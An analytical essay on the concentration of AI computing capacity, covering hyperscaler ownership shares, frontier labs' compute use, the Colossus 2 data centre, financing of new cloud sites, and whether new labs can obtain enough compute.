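A developer can train a frontier model without buying any accelerators. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing capacity, mostly from hyperscalers. New developers therefore depend on the companies that own large numbers of chips as well as those that make them.

### Ownership

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total. Nearly 4 million of those were TPUs, with a 90% confidence interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million.

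Nobody publishes a list of who owns which chips, so Epoch AI divides its estimates of total sales among the buyers. Nvidia has said its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data centre revenue, and Epoch AI splits that half among them using analysts' estimates and the companies' capital spending. It assigns every TPU to Google and every Trainium to Amazon.

An earlier version of the estimate put the hyperscalers' share at about two-thirds, up from about 60%. The revision raised both figures by three or four percentage points, so the size of the share is less certain than the fact that it rose. Gaps in Epoch AI's early data on chips other than Nvidia's may exaggerate the rise, because hyperscalers owned most of the missing chips, and those chips would have made up a larger part of the small total in early 2024.

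Ownership is still much less concentrated than chip design. Google's 25% and Meta's roughly 10% contribute 725 points to the HHI. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle together own another 36%, and none of them owns more than Google, so they add between 432 and 746 points. If many small owners hold the rest, the HHI is between about 1,150 and 1,500, below the American threshold of 1,800 and far below the 4,700 for chip designers.

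No ownership estimate for 2026 appears to be available yet. Nvidia's accounts suggest little change, since hyperscale customers provided 56% of its data centre revenue in the October quarter, compared with just over 55% in 2025. The hyperscalers were on course to make nearly $700 billion of capital investments in AI this year, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026).

### Use

The companies that own the most chips are not always the ones that use the most for frontier AI. The estimates below, from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), cover research, training and inference in December 2025.

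| Developer | Capacity used (million H100-equivalents) | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI together used about 3.5 million H100-equivalents, and all five developers used about 6.1 million. That total was 38% of the roughly 16 million running worldwide if chips take three months to install, or half of roughly 12 million if they take six.

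Of the two independent labs, OpenAI has the firmer figure, because it disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power. A separate calculation from its cloud spending gives almost the same result, 1.64 million. Anthropic's figure depends mainly on a leaked memo in which OpenAI estimated Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Anthropic spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025, which could mean that the memo's estimate was too high or that Anthropic's chips were cheaper.

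Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, compared with $6.8 billion in all of 2025. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion in 2026, an average of $12.5 billion per quarter. Some of the increase reflects higher prices, since the hourly cost of renting a GPU had risen about 30% by May, but both companies' shares of the world's computing capacity have probably grown.

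### Building Colossus 2

The largest known AI data centre is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. It belongs to SpaceXAI, the AI division SpaceX formed from Elon Musk's company xAI. Epoch AI most recently estimated that it has 1.475 million H100-equivalents, more than Anthropic used across all its sites a year ago. The timeline comes from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, except for the November figures. IT power is the power available to computing hardware, excluding cooling.

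| Date | IT power (megawatts) | Capacity (thousand H100-equivalents) | Estimated cost to date ($ billion) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| February 2025 (land clearing) | 0 | 0 | – |
| October 2025 | 239 | 278 | 9.1 |
| April 2026 | 490 | 556 | 18.6 |
| June 2026 | 946 | 1,112 | 35.8 |
| November 2026 | 1,246 | 1,475 | – |
| February 2027 (projected) | 1,531 | 1,824 | 58.0 |

Epoch AI bases these estimates on satellite images of cooling equipment and on SpaceX's disclosures. Its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, according to its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, estimated at 1,037 megawatts, could therefore be larger than Colossus 2.

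The first 110,000 Nvidia processors at Colossus 2 were running within eight months of land clearing, partly because xAI began with an existing building. By June the site had cost about $38 billion per gigawatt. Epoch AI's model of a typical one-gigawatt site gives the same figure, plus $0.9 billion a year to run it. Jensen Huang estimated up to $50 billion. Developing a new sequencer costs perhaps a hundredth as much as building a one-gigawatt site, but takes more than eight years.

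A builder with the money and the chips may still lack electricity. Power is cheap compared with the equipment. A one-gigawatt site running at 71% of capacity, with 14% extra for cooling and other overheads, uses about 7.1 billion kilowatt-hours a year, which costs $0.6 billion at 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. The total annual cost is about $8.5 billion, with the cost of the equipment spread over its working life. Doubling the price of electricity would raise that total by only 7%, so it can make sense to buy expensive power rather than wait for a grid connection.

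xAI did not wait. It installed gas turbines across the state border in Southaven, Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval. In April 2026 the civil rights organisation NAACP and two environmental law groups sued, alleging that the company was running turbines without permits. The energy data company Cleanview counted 59 turbines in satellite images from mid-May. When the NAACP asked for an emergency order to shut them down, xAI replied that its data centres "cannot currently function" without them.

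### New cloud companies

SpaceX has also become one of the largest new suppliers of rented computing capacity to AI developers. In May it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, its older Memphis site, to Anthropic, whose models compete directly with its own. In September SpaceX's finance chief put its income from renting out AI capacity at $41.1 billion a year (ServerNews, *SpaceX/xAI заполучила загадочного заказчика, который будет приносить ей $13,3 млрд в год*, 2026). Not all of those contracts can have been paying in full in the third quarter, because SpaceX's entire AI revenue for that quarter was $7.6 billion (Gerut, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, 2026).

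Those rents look very high. SpaceX had 1.7 gigawatts of capacity at the end of September, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports 1.7 Gigawatts of Compute Capacity as Sites Expand* (2026). The $41.1 billion comes to about $24 billion per gigawatt of that capacity, nearly three times the $8.5 billion annual cost in Epoch AI's model. Some contracts may cover capacity that SpaceX has yet to build, and its costs are probably above average. But the gap is large enough to suggest owners can charge far more than their costs during the shortage.

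Smaller cloud companies depend more on the incumbents. Some rely on Nvidia's financial backing, and hyperscalers are among their customers. Microsoft is listed as the user of a large CoreWeave site and of a site in Portugal that belongs to the British company Nscale. The Information described capital as the main bottleneck in its introduction to a discussion with executives from CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda.

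Fluidstack, another cloud company, shows how a small firm can get around that. It is leasing five American sites with 1.43 gigawatts of IT power for Anthropic's use. Separate project companies borrowed $15.2 billion to build them, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). Several of the developers, including TeraWulf and Cipher, had been bitcoin miners and already controlled sites with large power connections. Google protects the lenders against part of their losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent. At TeraWulf's Lake Mariner site in New York, Google could take over the lease, so a hyperscaler could end up with the data centre if Fluidstack failed.

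### Labs that build their own sites

In November 2025 Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, but it will not own most of that infrastructure. A group led by the investment firm Apollo agreed to lend $34.5 billion to a new company, AI XPV Platform, which buys over a gigawatt of TPU systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom covers up to $29 billion of the lenders' losses.

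Most of the debt that Broadcom supports carries 5.75% interest, while the debt without its support carries 8.5%. On the $24 billion at the lower rate, the difference is worth $660 million a year. Broadcom's promise saves at most that much, because those lenders also get repaid first, which lowers the rate too. Investors lent $4.5 billion without the promise, so a leading lab can borrow on its own reputation, though at a higher rate.

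Epoch AI concludes from these deals that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier computing. That may be true of Anthropic, whose annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $47 billion in five months. A lab would find it harder to borrow without such growth or a supplier willing to guarantee its debts, which may be why smaller cloud companies see capital as the obstacle.

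OpenAI's Stargate sites also rely on outside owners. Oracle owns the chips at Abilene in Texas, and the Japanese investment company SoftBank owns sites under construction in Ohio and Texas. xAI was the only major independent developer that owned most of its computers, and it is now part of SpaceX. Labs are gaining control over the design and location of their sites, but they still depend on chip suppliers and outside owners.

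### Governments

Companies rather than governments own most large AI computing clusters, according to ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?* JUPITER, a supercomputer in Germany financed by the European Union and German governments, opened in 2025 with about 24,000 Nvidia chips, each roughly as fast as an H100. It has less than 2% of Colossus 2's capacity. The EU also plans to support up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. If they used chips like those at Colossus 2, each would have about a sixth of that site's current capacity.

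G42, a state-backed technology company in the United Arab Emirates, owns Stargate UAE, where OpenAI is the listed user. Epoch AI projected that the site would have about 250,000 H100-equivalents by December 2026 and 2 million by January 2028. With 2 million, it would be a frontier site by today's standards, but it depends on the United States for its chips, export licences and tenant.

China has not yet built a data centre on the scale of Colossus 2 with its own chips. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

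### Can a new lab still get enough computing power?

The world's AI computing capacity is growing so fast that even a small part of it could supply a large lab. Cumulative sales roughly tripled in 2025 to about 20 million H100-equivalents, of which about 13 million were new that year. If 2.5 times as much is added in 2026, the new capacity will come to about 33 million. If hyperscalers and leading labs take 95% of that, the remaining 1.6 million would be nearly as much as OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

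New labs are getting contracts. Reflection AI, an American startup, agreed in June to rent computers from SpaceX for $150 million a month through 2029 (Constantin 2026, *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*). That would rent about 100,000 H100-equivalents at $2 per hour each, which is close to what Epoch AI estimates Anthropic paid in 2024. OpenAI had about that many at the end of 2023. Reflection probably gets fewer, because prices are higher in 2026.

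But the amount of compute needed to compete at the frontier is growing too. A hundred thousand H100-equivalents made Colossus 1 the world's largest data centre in September 2024, and is about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity today. Epoch AI expects the largest site to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, when Reflection will have two years left on its contract. Reflection could rent more capacity, but it would compete for it with developers that have far higher revenue.

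OpenAI and Anthropic probably used 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, the two companies quadruple their capacity every year while the world total triples. Starting from 20%, their combined share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. Epoch AI does not present this as a forecast, and the companies would have to keep finding the money to expand. World capacity may also grow less than threefold a year, in which case their share would rise faster.

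Long contracts help labs that cannot afford to buy chips, but they also take capacity off the market. Fluidstack's lease at Lake Mariner, for example, lasts ten years, with options for ten more. By the time such contracts end, newer chips will have made the original ones much less useful for training frontier models. A new lab therefore has to bid mainly for unreserved capacity.

Growing supply and rental contracts let a new lab train large models and develop new methods, but it is becoming harder for such a lab to match the computing power that the leaders use. A new lab could rent from several companies, including Google, Oracle, SpaceX and CoreWeave, so one refusal need not stop it in the way that losing Illumina's supply could have stopped a developer of cancer blood tests.

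Even that limited access depends on owners continuing to build. In June, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* projected that the hyperscalers' capital spending would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. The hyperscalers can borrow to keep expanding, as Anthropic's suppliers have. If lenders became more cautious, the companies that already had the most computers and the longest leases would be hurt least, while a new lab would find far less unreserved capacity to rent.
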